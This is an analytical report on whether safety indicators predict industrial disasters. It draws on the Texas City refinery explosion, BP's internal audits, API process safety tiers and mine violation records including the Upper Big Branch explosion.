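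Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Linking OII and RMP data*, tested it by joining two federal databases. One held the accident histories that plants must file if they store more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. The other held the injury and illness counts that employers give to the workplace safety regulator. The databases shared no identification number, so the researchers matched plants by name and street address, which gave them 1,086 plants for 1996 to 2000.

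Plants that had a major accident had lower injury rates than the others. The researchers counted an accident as major if it caused a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage. The 53 plants that had one averaged 2.6 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, and the rest averaged 3.5.

The inverse relationship between injuries and explosions arises because different industries have different dangers. Poultry processors have more injured workers than petrochemical plants but much smaller stocks of hazardous chemicals. To allow for this, Elliott and colleagues gave every plant a hazard score, which rises by one point each time the stock of a listed chemical doubles from its reporting threshold. Plants with higher scores tended to have lower injury rates (a correlation of −0.44).

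Once they adjusted for the score, the injury rate had no statistically significant relation to major accidents. Plants with more than 10 injuries a year per 100 workers seemed to have more chemical accidents that hurt someone, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The results were similar when food processors and chemical manufacturers were analyzed separately. A low injury rate is therefore not evidence that a plant is unlikely to have an explosion, though a very high rate may be a mild reason for concern.

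The study is inconclusive. It covered few major accidents, and most were far less serious than a disaster, since only 3 of the 1,086 plants had had a fatal one. A hazard score based on stocks also doesn't account for the condition of the pipes. Still, if injury rates strongly predicted major accidents, some association should have remained after the adjustment.

### The four tiers of process safety events

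The obvious alternative to counting injuries at a refinery is to count failures of the plant. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. According to its *Status Change Summary*, after Texas City it recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union lead the writing of a standard for counting these failures. The unions withdrew from the committee in August 2009, according to slides by Keim, who presented the standard on API's behalf. The first edition came out in 2010.

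The current edition of API's *Recommended Practice 754* dates from 2021 and sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count losses of containment, meaning releases of material from the equipment that should hold it, with the more consequential releases in tier 1. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as a relief valve opening because the pressure rose too far. Tier 4 covers operating discipline and the performance of the management system, such as whether inspections happen on time. The standard leaves out slips, trips and falls.

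Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions and are suitable for public reporting, so outsiders can compare refineries. But a refinery may go years without a large release. Tiers 3 and 4 supply many more events, but each company defines its own measures and keeps them for internal use. A refinery could improve its tier 3 figures by changing what counts as a challenge to a safety system.

Keim's slides draw the tiers as a pyramid, which, like Heinrich's triangle, suggests that fewer events at the bottom will mean fewer at the top. The assumption is more plausible here because every tier concerns the same kind of accident. Hopkins made a related point in *Thinking about process safety* (2009) about the official review that faulted BP for relying on "lagging" indicators, which count harm already done, instead of "leading" ones, which are supposed to give advance warning. He argued that the injury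 count was a poor indicator because it measured the wrong kind of safety, not because it was lagging, and that an earlier measure of the same kind would have been no better.

There is little direct evidence that the lower tiers predict the upper ones. *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019) found little published empirical research on such indicators and no demonstration of the expected link between leading and lagging ones. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority initiated a review of 174 documents, which found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and the risk of a major accident, according to the summary in JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries*. YHEC's *Scoping Review of Leading Indicators* (2024), written for a safety charity, also reports that researchers have struggled to find significant relationships.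 These reviews don't prove that the lower tiers are useless, because major accidents are so rare that even a good indicator would be hard to validate against them.

Researchers have had more success in predicting leaks. Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet (2011) surveyed 2,188 workers on 28 offshore oil and gas installations about how seriously people there took safety, and counted hydrocarbon leaks for a year before and a year after. According to Yorio and colleagues, installations where workers gave worse answers had more leaks in the following year. But leaks in the preceding year also predicted the answers. Ageing pipework, for example, could cause leaks every year and lead workers to give worse answers, in which case adding the survey might barely improve a prediction based on last year's leak count. According to SHP's *Safety Indicators*, a study of 50 BP sites on land by Bitar and colleagues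 (2018) similarly found fewer spills and injuries where trust was higher.

Both studies link something like tier 4 to releases, which is the most encouraging evidence for the scheme. Neither study covers explosions. The reason for linking leaks to explosions is more physical than statistical, since escaped flammable gas needs only air and a spark to explode.

Counts of safety activities should be read with more caution than counts of leaks. Lingard and colleagues (2017) followed one large construction project for five years. Safety talks and audit results predicted later injury rates, but injury rates also predicted how often managers later held talks and audits. Twenty safety talks in a month may therefore mean that managers are diligent or that several people have just been hurt. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, teaches sites in its workshop *Process Safety Metrics*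 to test each of their tier 3 and 4 measures for "leading value". An outsider can reasonably ask whether a company has done this testing and which measures it dropped as a result.

### A test for a single event

Severity is a poor way to sort a log, since a cut hand does more harm than a roof fall that hits nobody. Bellamy (2015) suggests a better one. From 23,000 serious reportable incidents, Yorio and colleagues report, she concluded that frequent minor events can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. Together with the definition of a precursor as an event one failure away from a serious accident, this leads to a simple test:

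1. Name the serious accident that the event could have become, and describe how.
2. List the safeguards that still stood in the way.
3. Count the event only if at most one safeguard was left.

Luck doesn't count as a safeguard, so if a beam lands where a worker stood a minute earlier, nothing protected the worker. A device belongs on the list of safeguards only if there is reason to believe it would have worked, and two devices that depend on the same power supply count as one. The invented cases below show why a short label such as "gas leak" isn't enough to decide whether an event warns of a serious accident.

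| Logged event | Possible serious accident | Safeguards left | Count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder slips, painter drops half a metre | None likely | Not applicable | No |
| Ladder slips, painter without a harness falls six metres and is only bruised | Fatal fall | None | Yes, for falls |
| Small gas leak outdoors, with working detector and shut-off valve | Explosion | Open air, spark-proof equipment, detection with shut-off | No |
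| Same leak in a closed room, with the detector switched off | Explosion | Spark-proof equipment | Yes, for explosions |
| Tank's overfill alarm fails a routine test, automatic cut-off passes | Overflow and fire | Operator watching the gauge, cut-off | No |
| Alarm and cut-off both fail | Overflow and fire | Operator watching the gauge | Yes, for explosions and fires |

Neither ladder incident belongs in a count of warnings about explosions, but the second painter could have died. Slips and falls caused about a tenth of the deaths in the mining data, so a reader who excluded every ladder incident would miss a real danger. The solution is to keep a separate count of warnings for each kind of serious accident and never add the counts together.

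Whether a gas leak warns of a serious accident depends on details that a log may omit. The entry "minor leak at flange, tightened" doesn't show whether the leak was indoors or whether the detector was on. It's better to mark such an entry as undecided and ask for the missing details than to assume that the safeguards were in place. If a company can't supply these details for most of its leaks, its investigations are probably too shallow to support any estimate of risk.

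A dead alarm differs from the other events because nobody notices it until somebody tests it or needs it. A plant that tests monthly will find more failures than one that tests yearly, even if its alarms are better, so failures are best counted per test. How long the alarm was dead also matters. If it passed its test in January and failed the next one in June, operators may have filled the tank for up to five months without it.

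The cut-off at one safeguard is somewhat arbitrary, since some safeguards are much more reliable than others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem in its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, discussed in the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The program estimates how likely each event would have been to damage the reactor core, given what had already failed. This requires a detailed model of the plant, which most organizations other than nuclear operators don't have.

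The simple test also has weaknesses. A manager who doesn't want to count an event can usually think of another safeguard, so two people should grade a sample of entries separately, at least one of them from outside the organization. Nobody has shown that counts made this way predict serious accidents better than raw totals. The case for the test is that it removes events that could not lead to the accident in question, such as the many back strains in a mine's injury log.

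It will also remove most of the log. A refinery with 400 entries might be left with three, and a change from three to five the next year could easily be chance. With so few events, reading each one makes more sense than plotting a trend. If the same safeguard was the last one left in several of them, a reader should ask when that safeguard was last tested.

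## Reading internal audits and what was done about their findings

Internal audits are the obvious place to check whether anyone tests a plant's last safeguards. The best-documented audits and responses are from BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. BP's own auditors had described many of the underlying faults years earlier.

Two bodies later published the record of BP's internal audits and its response to them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports the federal investigation of the accident. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, examined all five of BP's US refineries. BP set up the panel at the Board's urging and did not ask it to find the cause of the explosion.

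On the day of the accident, operators were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for high-octane petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control screen showed about 8 feet, and a separate high-level alarm had failed. The liquid overflowed into a 1950s disposal drum with a stack that opened to the air. It shot out of the top of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was a contractor in or near the office trailers, some of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

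### What BP knew, and when

| Date | What the record contained | Who had it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Two incidents at the same disposal drum, and an action to review its adequacy | Refinery | Nobody completed the review |
| March 2001 | Audit: many overdue inspections of relief systems, alarms and vessels; outdated procedures | Refinery managers | Auditors found overdue inspections again in 2004 |
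| August 2002 | Study: over 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years, "serious concerns" about a major incident | Site director, London executives | Repairs mainly to tanks, docks and utilities; no study of what the process units needed |
| September 2003 | Maintenance review: the part of the refinery that later exploded fell below the minimum on 22 of 24 elements | Refinery managers | A 2004 goal to cut maintenance spending by 25% |
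| September 2003 | Audit: plant in poor condition, overdue actions, too little money | Site director, who remarked that "many things have shown up before" | A programme aimed largely at workers' behaviour; most new money waited for the 2005 budget |
| March 2004 | Audit: 20% of open actions overdue; no design calculations for many relief valves | Refinery managers | The relief study was still missing a year later |
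| March 2004 | Review of 35 BP audits worldwide: rule-breaking tolerated, major hazards poorly understood | BP's head of refining and marketing | Reviews of work permits and vehicle safety |
| January 2005 | Staff survey: "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | Site leaders, then two refining vice-presidents | Site leaders accepted it and asked for $41 million more in 2006 |

The 1994 item comes from a statement that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) issued with its report, the findings on overdue inspections come from the Baker Panel, and the rest come from the Board's report.

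The incident log was much less informative than the audits. Vapour or liquid had escaped from the same drum eight times before. Three of these releases were in none of BP's databases, and BP logged the other five as environmental releases. BP investigated two of the eight as safety incidents according to the Chemical Safety Board's report, or three according to its statement. The liquid had also risen above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of the tower's startups in the previous five years. The control computer stored these readings, but operators didn't report them and managers didn't look at them. Those startups are better candidates for precursors than any of the auditors' findings.

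### The injury rate that reassured London

In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that the site had its "best ever" recordable injury rate. A contractor had died in a fall that May, and two workers died of burns from hot water and steam in September. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the injury rate excluded deaths, so none of the three would have raised it. BP's vice-president for refining safety later said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

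The number of leaks, or losses of containment, at BP's Texas City refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. BP counted these leaks but did not use the counts to manage the refinery. Executives saw less than the site did because staff combined the refineries' safety reports before sending them up. The 2004 summary for BP's chief executive reported "real advancements" but omitted the three major accidents at Texas City that year.

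BP's own investigation instead stressed that staff had not followed established procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, reports that BP disagreed with parts of the Board's findings but did not say which. The role of money is also less clear than the table may suggest. Total maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase paid for breakdowns, and the Baker Panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work.

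### What the case proves

The audits show that BP had the information, but not that anyone could have predicted the explosion from them, because the investigators knew which unit had exploded before they began reading. The Board's staff went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed 370 people, and a search on that scale would probably turn up alarming sentences at many refineries that never explode.

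The most quoted warning comes from a business plan dated eight days before the explosion, which listed as a key risk that the refinery would "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". That was roughly the site's usual rate, since 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, an average of one every 16 months. In 2001 managers had similarly predicted a death within three to four years. Both predictions were correct, but neither was about an explosion.

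The audit findings need the same treatment. Several match what went wrong:

| Finding | What happened in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Operating procedures out of date (2001) | Staff had marked an outdated startup procedure as current |
| No design calculations for many relief valves (2004) | The drum and its piping were too small for the overflow |
| Changes made before anyone approved them (2001, 2004) | Contractors had used a trailer near the unit since November without final approval |
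| Tests of critical alarms and instruments overdue (2001, 2004) | The tower's gauge and high-level alarm gave no warning |

Neither audit had a finding that named the unit that exploded, although the findings look damning together. They described the refinery as a whole, which had 30 process units, and would have matched an explosion in almost any of them. The last row is also a weaker match than it seems, because the refinery had never put the tower's level instruments on its list of critical instruments. Managers could have caught up on every overdue test on that list without testing the tower's level instruments.

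How well repeat audit findings predict an explosion depends on how common they are at refineries that don't explode. Suppose 5 of 100 refineries have an explosion over some period, and all 5 had repeat findings beforehand. If the other 95 had them too, the findings don't help identify which refineries are more likely to explode. If only 19 of the 95 had them, a refinery with repeat findings had a 21% chance of exploding (5 in 24) and a refinery without them had none. Reports on the five explosions can't show which case is true, because they don't cover the other 95 refineries.

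BP's other four US refineries are the nearest thing to a comparison group, and the Baker Panel reported repeat audit findings at all four as well as at Texas City. At Carson in California, auditors found 650 pressure relief valves and 62 pressure vessels past their inspection dates in 2002, then 134 valves and 166 vessels in 2005. At Toledo in Ohio, 44 safety valves were overdue in 2001 and 54 in 2004. Someone who had read only the lists of repeat findings in early 2005 would have had little reason to single out Texas City. The US Department of Energy (2007), which oversees nuclear sites, likewise told its contractors that they had faced conditions similar to those that preceded the Texas City explosion.

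Texas City did stand out in other records. It logged 607 leaks in 2004, while Toledo, the next worst of the five refineries for leaks, logged 99 in 2005 and Carson logged 17. Texas City was one of the largest refineries in the country, but size alone doesn't explain a count about 35 times Carson's. Some of the gap could come from different definitions or better reporting. Texas City also accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process safety incidents in the first part of 2004. Five refineries are too few to establish a rule, and the panel chose them because one had exploded. Still, this comparison favours counting leaks over counting repeat findings.

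Hindsight also can't account for all of the evidence. Within five months of the explosion, equipment failures caused two more serious incidents in other units at Texas City, one of which cost a reported $30 million. Auditors had complained about the upkeep of equipment across the refinery before the explosion. Their findings could not show which unit would have an accident or when, but the auditors seem to have been right that the whole site was in bad condition.

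Toledo later had its own fatal accident, a naphtha release and fire that killed two workers in 2022. It came far too late to count as evidence that the findings of the 2001 and 2004 audits were predictive, since most large refineries have an accident within two decades.

### Do better audits go with fewer deaths?

The direct way to answer is to score many organizations on their safety arrangements and compare their outcomes. Kernisan, Lee and colleagues (2009) did this in *Association Between Hospital-Reported Leapfrog Safe Practices Scores and Inpatient Mortality*. The Leapfrog Group, a coalition founded by large US employers, asks hospitals to report which recommended safety practices they have adopted, and publishes their rankings. The researchers matched the 2006 scores of 155 urban hospitals to the records of about 1.8 million stays and adjusted death rates for differences between patients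 and hospitals.

The adjusted death rate was 1.97% for hospitals in the lowest quarter of scores, 2.04% and 1.96% for the next two quarters, and 2.00% for the highest. As far as these data show, choosing a hospital by the published ranking would not have reduced a patient's risk of dying.

Each of the four rates was uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points, so a real difference of a few percent between good and bad scorers could have gone undetected. Total mortality is also a blunt measure of safety, as it was for the English hospitals. Finally, the hospitals scored themselves, so nobody can tell from the study whether the practices are useless or whether hospitals claimed practices that they followed only on paper, though the distinction makes no practical difference to an outsider who sees only the score.

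In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae classified the corrective actions that came out of safety audits. They found that the actions mostly fixed paperwork and seldom changed equipment or the way people did dangerous work. An organization could therefore complete a long list of corrective actions while leaving its hazards largely unchanged.

This is useful evidence about what audits contain, but it doesn't measure accidents, and some corrections to documents matter. At Texas City, the startup procedure lacked instructions the operators needed, and out-of-date data sheets probably led technicians to miscalibrate the tower's gauge. A high share of paperwork actions should reduce the weight given to the total, but someone still has to review each action.

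### Comfort without information

Some scholars think safety paperwork can mislead even when auditors are careful. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organization's system of controls instead of the work itself, because the system is easier to check, and that organizations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), describes "fantasy documents", such as cleanup plans for enormous oil spills. Nobody has the experience to carry out these plans, but they persuade the public that experts have the danger under control. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for a related problem in which a safety activity makes people more confident without giving them much knowledge of how safe they are.

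The January 2005 staff survey at the Texas City refinery found a habit of ticking boxes and then forgetting the risk. The Chemical Safety Board found that staff had ticked off critical startup steps that nobody had carried out, and had marked the danger of overfilling the tower as not credible. The refinery's maintenance software let workers close a repair order without doing the repair.

The Texas City audits were full of bad news, and the site director called the 2003 audit disappointing. The executives took comfort from the injury rate and from summaries that left the bad news out. Texas City is therefore a better example of people failing to act on information than of audits failing to produce it.

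That supports the opposing view, that audits fall short in scope and follow-up and that companies can fix both. The Baker Panel took this view. It criticized BP's audits for relying on auditors from other BP sites, for checking mainly whether required systems existed, and for letting each refinery decide when an action was finished. BP responded by creating a separate audit group that was to hire about half its auditors from outside, sample more deeply, and verify that sites had completed their actions. These changes are reasonable, but the panel's report came too early to show whether they prevented accidents, as the panel acknowledged.

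A count of closed safety recommendations shows how many actions were completed, but not how many accidents they prevented. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, lists 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations from Texas City as successfully closed. Most of them led to something definite, such as an industry standard that keeps lightweight trailers out of hazardous areas. In the one still open, the Board asks the workplace safety regulator to make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts. The benefit of the trailer standard is the easiest to believe in, because it removes structures that could collapse on people in an explosion.

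A company could test the two views by choosing half its sites at random and having outsiders verify every corrective action there. The repair view predicts fewer leaks at those sites within a few years, while Power's view predicts better paperwork about verification. Until someone runs this experiment, the details of a particular audit are a better guide than either theory.

### How to read an audit

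The first thing to check about an audit is its scope. The 2001 and 2004 audits of the Texas City refinery, which had 30 process units, took a week each, and the auditors looked mainly at management systems instead of checking what people did. An audit like that can establish that a procedure for testing alarms exists, but it is weak evidence that the alarms work. It helps to ask for a list of the units the auditors entered and the equipment they examined, and to check that it includes the equipment meant to prevent a serious accident.

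The reader also needs to know how the auditors chose their sample. Suppose they tested 10 relief valves out of 1,000 and found no faults. If a quarter of all the valves were faulty, a random sample of 10 would still contain no faulty ones about 6% of the time, so the clean result rules out little except a very high fault rate. It rules out even less if the site's managers picked the 10 valves.

It also matters who chose the auditor, and the experiments on auditors' pay described later support this. BP's auditors came from its other refineries, so they knew the equipment, but the Baker Panel thought they mostly compared one BP site with BP's practices elsewhere. The reader should also find out who received the full report. BP's refinery managers had wide freedom in how they responded to findings, and executives above them saw little more than an occasional summary. An outsider should ask for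 the site's own report, since the summary may omit the worst findings.

Findings are easier to judge when sorted by whether they concern equipment, the way people work, or documents. "Shut-off valve failed its test" is an equipment finding, "operators bypass the alarm during startup" is about how people work, and "procedure lacks a signature" is about a document. An overdue valve inspection is harder to place. It means nobody knows whether the valve works, which is serious if the valve is the last safeguard against an explosion. If an audit of an old plant contains only document findings, the most likely explanation is that the auditors reviewed paperwork without inspecting the plant.

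Identifying repeat findings requires the previous audit, which US refineries must keep. A finding that reappears after three years means that the correction failed or was never made. All five BP refineries had repeat findings, so their presence alone should change a risk estimate only slightly. A repeat finding deserves more attention when it involves the same piece of equipment, when the number of overdue items has grown, or when it concerns a safeguard against a large release. At Texas City, some recommendations from 1993 were still open in 2001.

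Counts of overdue actions are hard to interpret. The Baker Panel reported 1,803 overdue piping inspections at Toledo and 362 at Carson at the end of 2005. But Toledo counted single points on a pipe, while Carson counted whole piping systems, each with many points, so Carson could easily have been the worse of the two. Falling totals can also mislead. Overdue inspections at Texas City dropped from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, the year before the explosion. The breakdown for the early years is incomplete, so part of that drop may reflect changes in what the refinery counted.

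Closure percentages have the same weakness. The refinery closed 79% of its process safety actions in 2004, down from 95% in 2002, but by the end of 2004 it had closed only 33% of the actions from incident investigations. A company could make itself look better by quoting only the 79%. Managers can also remove an action from the overdue count by extending its deadline. The age of each open action, counted from the date of the original finding, is harder to manipulate, and a list of the ten oldest often reveals more than the percentage.

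Finally, someone has to check that closed actions were actually carried out. At BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, staff closed a 2002 finding about untested fire-water systems by promising to do the tests. Auditors in 2005 found no sign of the tests and wrote that the finding had been closed "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". At the Carson refinery, staff closed audit actions once they had a plan. Before 2005, nobody from outside a BP refinery checked its closed actions until the next audit, three years later.

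A visitor can do this check in a day by picking 20 closed actions at random, excluding any that only changed a document, and asking to see the valve, alarm or test result for each. If 15 have really been done, the best estimate is that a quarter of all such actions are unfinished, but the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Out of 200 such actions, between 17 and 98 would be unfinished. Even at the low end, managers would believe they have 17 safeguards that are not in place.

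## Reading inspection reports and violation records

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), a federal agency, must fully inspect every working underground mine in the United States four times a year and every working surface mine twice. It publishes the violations its inspectors find at each mine. Researchers have struggled to show that mines with more violations go on to have more accidents, even though independent inspectors applying the same rules everywhere should produce better evidence than a company's own audits.

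### From a visit to a number

*Regulation Enforcement* (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022) describes how inspectors cite and fine mines. An inspector who believes a mine has broken a rule issues a citation, which names the rule and sets a deadline for fixing the problem. If the mine misses the deadline, the inspector can issue a withdrawal order, which closes the affected area or takes the equipment out of use. The inspector also grades how likely an injury is, how bad it would be, how many workers it could affect and how negligent the operator was. A formula calculates the fine from these grades and the mine's size and history.

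AI Analytics' *MSHA citation 8090939*, a copy of one entry in the agency's open data, records that an inspector cited the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia for breaking a ventilation rule on 16 September 2009. The mine exploded in April 2010. The inspector had judged that a permanent injury to two workers was reasonably likely and that the operator was moderately negligent. The operator contested the $2,106 fine but paid it in full.

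The entry also carries the mark "significant and substantial", or S&S, which means the hazard is reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness. According to MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At a Glance* (2025), the agency issued 94,622 citations and orders in fiscal year 2024, and 19% of them were S&S.

A mine that inspectors visit often will collect more citations than an equally careless mine they seldom visit. The MSHA website therefore has a calculator that gives a mine's S&S citations and orders per 100 inspection hours. This correction is necessary, but it can mislead when it is used to compare different kinds of mines, as the agency's 2024 totals show.

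| | Coal mines | Metal and nonmetal mines |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and orders per mine | 41 | 4.7 |
| Inspection hours per mine | 224 | 20 |
| Citations and orders per 100 inspection hours | 18 | 24 |
| Deaths per 100 million hours worked | 8.8 | 4.6 |

Coal mines look far worse than other mines by the raw count of violations and somewhat better by violations per inspection hour, although coal miners were almost twice as likely to die per hour worked. Coal had the higher death rate in six of the seven years from 2018 to 2024. Inspectors in a coal mine probably spend many hours travelling through tunnels and sampling air, which lowers the violation rate without making the mine safer. The hours also include time spent writing citations, so each additional violation slightly increases the denominator. The rate works for comparing one underground coal mine with another, but not for comparing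 a coal mine with a gravel pit.

### Do more citations mean more danger?

More dangerous mines are inspected more often. Kniesner and Leeth (2003), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, explain that mines releasing a lot of explosive gas are inspected every 5, 10 or 15 days, and that accidents bring further investigations. A dangerous mine therefore tends to have more citations. But each citation also requires the operator to fix something, and a mine that has just fixed 40 faults should be safer than it was. If the two effects were equally strong, a researcher would find no relation between citations and later injuries, even though inspectors had measured the danger accurately and reduced it.

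Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014), in *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*, studied about 13,000 mines. They tested how one more citation in a given year changed the number of injuries a mine reported the next year, controlling for its workforce, working hours and previous injuries.

| One more citation for | Change in next year's injuries, 2003–2005 | Change in next year's injuries, 2006–2010 |
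|---|---|---|
| Any violation | −1.5% | −0.2% |
| An S&S violation | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| Lacking an adequate safety plan | −4.5% | −4.8% |
| Failing to check for hazards | −4.4% | −5.8% |
| Failing to investigate an accident or follow up hearing loss | −18.5% | −10.1% |

Every figure is negative, so more citations were followed by slightly fewer injuries a year later. The researchers suggest that citations about planning and checking teach managers how to prevent accidents, whereas a citation for an unguarded machine only gets that machine fixed. This is possible, but the large effect in the last row comes from a type of citation that only about one mine in 50 received each year. A mine usually gets one after an accident, often in an unusually bad year, so its injuries would probably have fallen the next year anyway. Adjusting for the previous year's injuries may not fully correct for this.

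The study suggests that one more citation, even an S&S citation, is no reason to expect more injuries next year. It is weaker evidence on whether heavily cited mines are more dangerous in general, because its models give each mine and each owner its own typical injury level. The injuries it counted were also mostly everyday ones, reported by the mines themselves.

Kniesner and Leeth fitted more than 200 models to quarterly data on underground coal mines from 1983 to 1997. When they used inspections at the mine itself, none of the models showed that inspections reduced injuries. They attributed this to injuries triggering inspections, so they then measured how strict inspectors had been at other mines in the same district. Only one of these models met their criteria for a favourable effect. In that model, a 10% increase in inspections that led to fines was associated with 2.5% fewer injuries.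 One such result among so many models could easily be due to chance, and Kniesner and Leeth acknowledge this by calling it cherry-picked.

From that model they calculated that preventing one injury would take 3,584 extra inspections and cost about twice as much as the injury. This seems to be a mistake, because the model predicts injuries at a single mine. The 3,584 inspections would therefore prevent one injury at each of the 572 mines, or one injury for about every six inspections. The most favourable estimate thus implies that inspections would cost far less than the injuries they prevent, but there is little reason to trust it.

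### Does inspection itself prevent injuries?

Choosing workplaces at random solves much of the problem, because dangerous workplaces are then no more likely to be inspected than safe ones. California's workplace safety regulator inspected some firms in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not inspected.

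Injuries fell by an average of 9.5% after an inspection and their cost fell by 26%, according to the Department of Labor's review of the study. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims and found no loss of jobs or sales. The department rates the evidence as only moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator had drawn its random sample, so they chose comparison firms themselves by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely. This is still the cleanest evidence that inspection reduces injuries, though it covers ordinary injuries at single-site firms, not explosions.

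Levine and colleagues compared inspected firms with uninspected ones, so their study is not evidence that inspectors' findings predict accidents. A visit might make managers more careful however many violations the inspector wrote up. To test whether the findings predict accidents, a researcher would have to compare randomly inspected firms that had many violations with those that had few. Even that comparison would understate how well inspectors recognize danger if firms fixed the worst faults first.

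Gmeiner and Gmeiner studied two changes in mine enforcement in 2007. In April, MSHA raised its fines steeply (in the government's example, one company's average fine rose from $68 to $586), and in October it promised to carry out every inspection required by law. The higher fines had no detectable effect on accidents. After the October announcement, accidents fell at mines whose local office had increased its inspections more than most, by an estimated 42% or so at surface mines and about 22% underground.

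These estimates look too large. Average accidents fell by 9% at surface mines where inspections increased more and by 6% at other surface mines. At underground mines, they fell by 9% where inspections increased more and by 12% elsewhere. The much larger estimates compare each group with its own earlier trend and extend the difference over two years, so they hold only if those trends would otherwise have continued. The study supports the view that frequent inspection helps, but gives little idea of how much.

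### The explosion at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners and injured two at Upper Big Branch, a mine run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. According to MSHA's investigation, methane had collected at one end of a long coal face, where a roof fall had restricted airflow. The company had installed one row of extra roof supports there instead of the required two. A cutting machine with worn bits and seven missing water sprays then hit sandstone, and the hot metal it left on the rock ignited the gas.

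About two minutes later the flame reached a larger pocket of methane. The small explosion that followed set off the coal dust that had built up throughout the mine. Spreading enough crushed rock over the dust would have stopped it from burning, but the company had used far too little. The blast killed miners as far as 5,000 feet away. Massey blamed a sudden inrush of gas. MSHA rejected that explanation because it did not fit the path of the flames or the amount of gas detected.

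The mine had a bad violation record before the explosion. MSHA stated in a later briefing for President Obama that it had issued 515 citations and orders there in 2009. These included 48 withdrawal orders for serious violations that the operator knew about or should have known about. The mine's rate of such orders was nearly 19 times the national rate. The average US mine received about 14 citations a year in that period, although most mines are much smaller.

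Some of the citations concerned the kinds of safeguard that later failed. MSHA's *Mine Citation/Order* (2009) records that in April an inspector found no up-to-date dates, times or initials to show that anyone had examined one area before the day shift. An August MSHA citation describes damaged airlock doors that let air through. The September citation was for breaking the same ventilation rule that the company broke by running the cutting machine without its sprays. A reader could not have predicted the explosion from these citations, since large coal mines receive many like them, but they did show repeated trouble with ventilation and with the checks meant to find hazards.

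### Why the mine escaped the strongest sanction

A 1977 law lets MSHA act against a mine with a pattern of S&S violations. Once a mine has that status, inspectors can close the affected area each time they find another S&S violation. As of 2010, MSHA had never successfully used this power, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010). The agency had limited its own use of the power in 1990 by adopting rules that required it to warn a mine first and to count only final citations, so a company could keep a citation out of the count for as long as it was contesting it.

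Starting in 2007, a computer program screened each mine's record for the previous two years. It flagged 89 mines in five rounds. MSHA sent warnings to 68 and excluded the other 21, 10 of them because managers had limited how many mines each office or district could take on. District managers eventually recommended 9 mines for the sanction, but MSHA did not enforce it against any of them.

A programming error involving eight citations kept Upper Big Branch off the latest warning list, according to Claims Journal's *Computer Error Kept West Virginia Mine from Receiving Safety Warning* (2010). Joseph Main, the head of MSHA, said the error had no impact on the disaster, because the mine had cut its violations by nearly 65% without a warning. He was probably right that a warning would have changed little. A warned mine could avoid the sanction by cutting its rate of S&S violations by 30%, or by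 reaching the national average for similar mines. If the 65% fall applied to S&S violations too, Upper Big Branch would have easily met the 30% target before it exploded.

### The two sets of books

The number of recorded violations can fall because a mine has fewer faults or because inspectors see fewer of them. At Upper Big Branch, staff on the surface routinely and illegally warned miners underground that inspectors had arrived. The miners could then hide or fix hazards, and the company changed the airflow in areas where inspectors planned to go. A court convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to investigators about these warnings.

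Mines must keep an examination book that lists every hazard they find and that inspectors and miners can read. Upper Big Branch also kept production and maintenance books for internal use. Safety+Health's *MSHA* describes a briefing at which an MSHA official explained that keeping a second set of books was legal but leaving hazards out of the official book was not. He gave three dates on which safety problems appeared only in the internal books. The internal books also recorded the practice of removing water sprays from the cutting machine.

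MSHA found after the explosion that the mine had reported only about half of its 2009 accidents. The agency ran an anonymous hotline but had received no complaints about conditions underground for roughly four years, because managers had threatened the jobs of people who raised concerns. At a mine with hundreds of citations a year, a lack of complaints is more likely to reflect fear than safe conditions.

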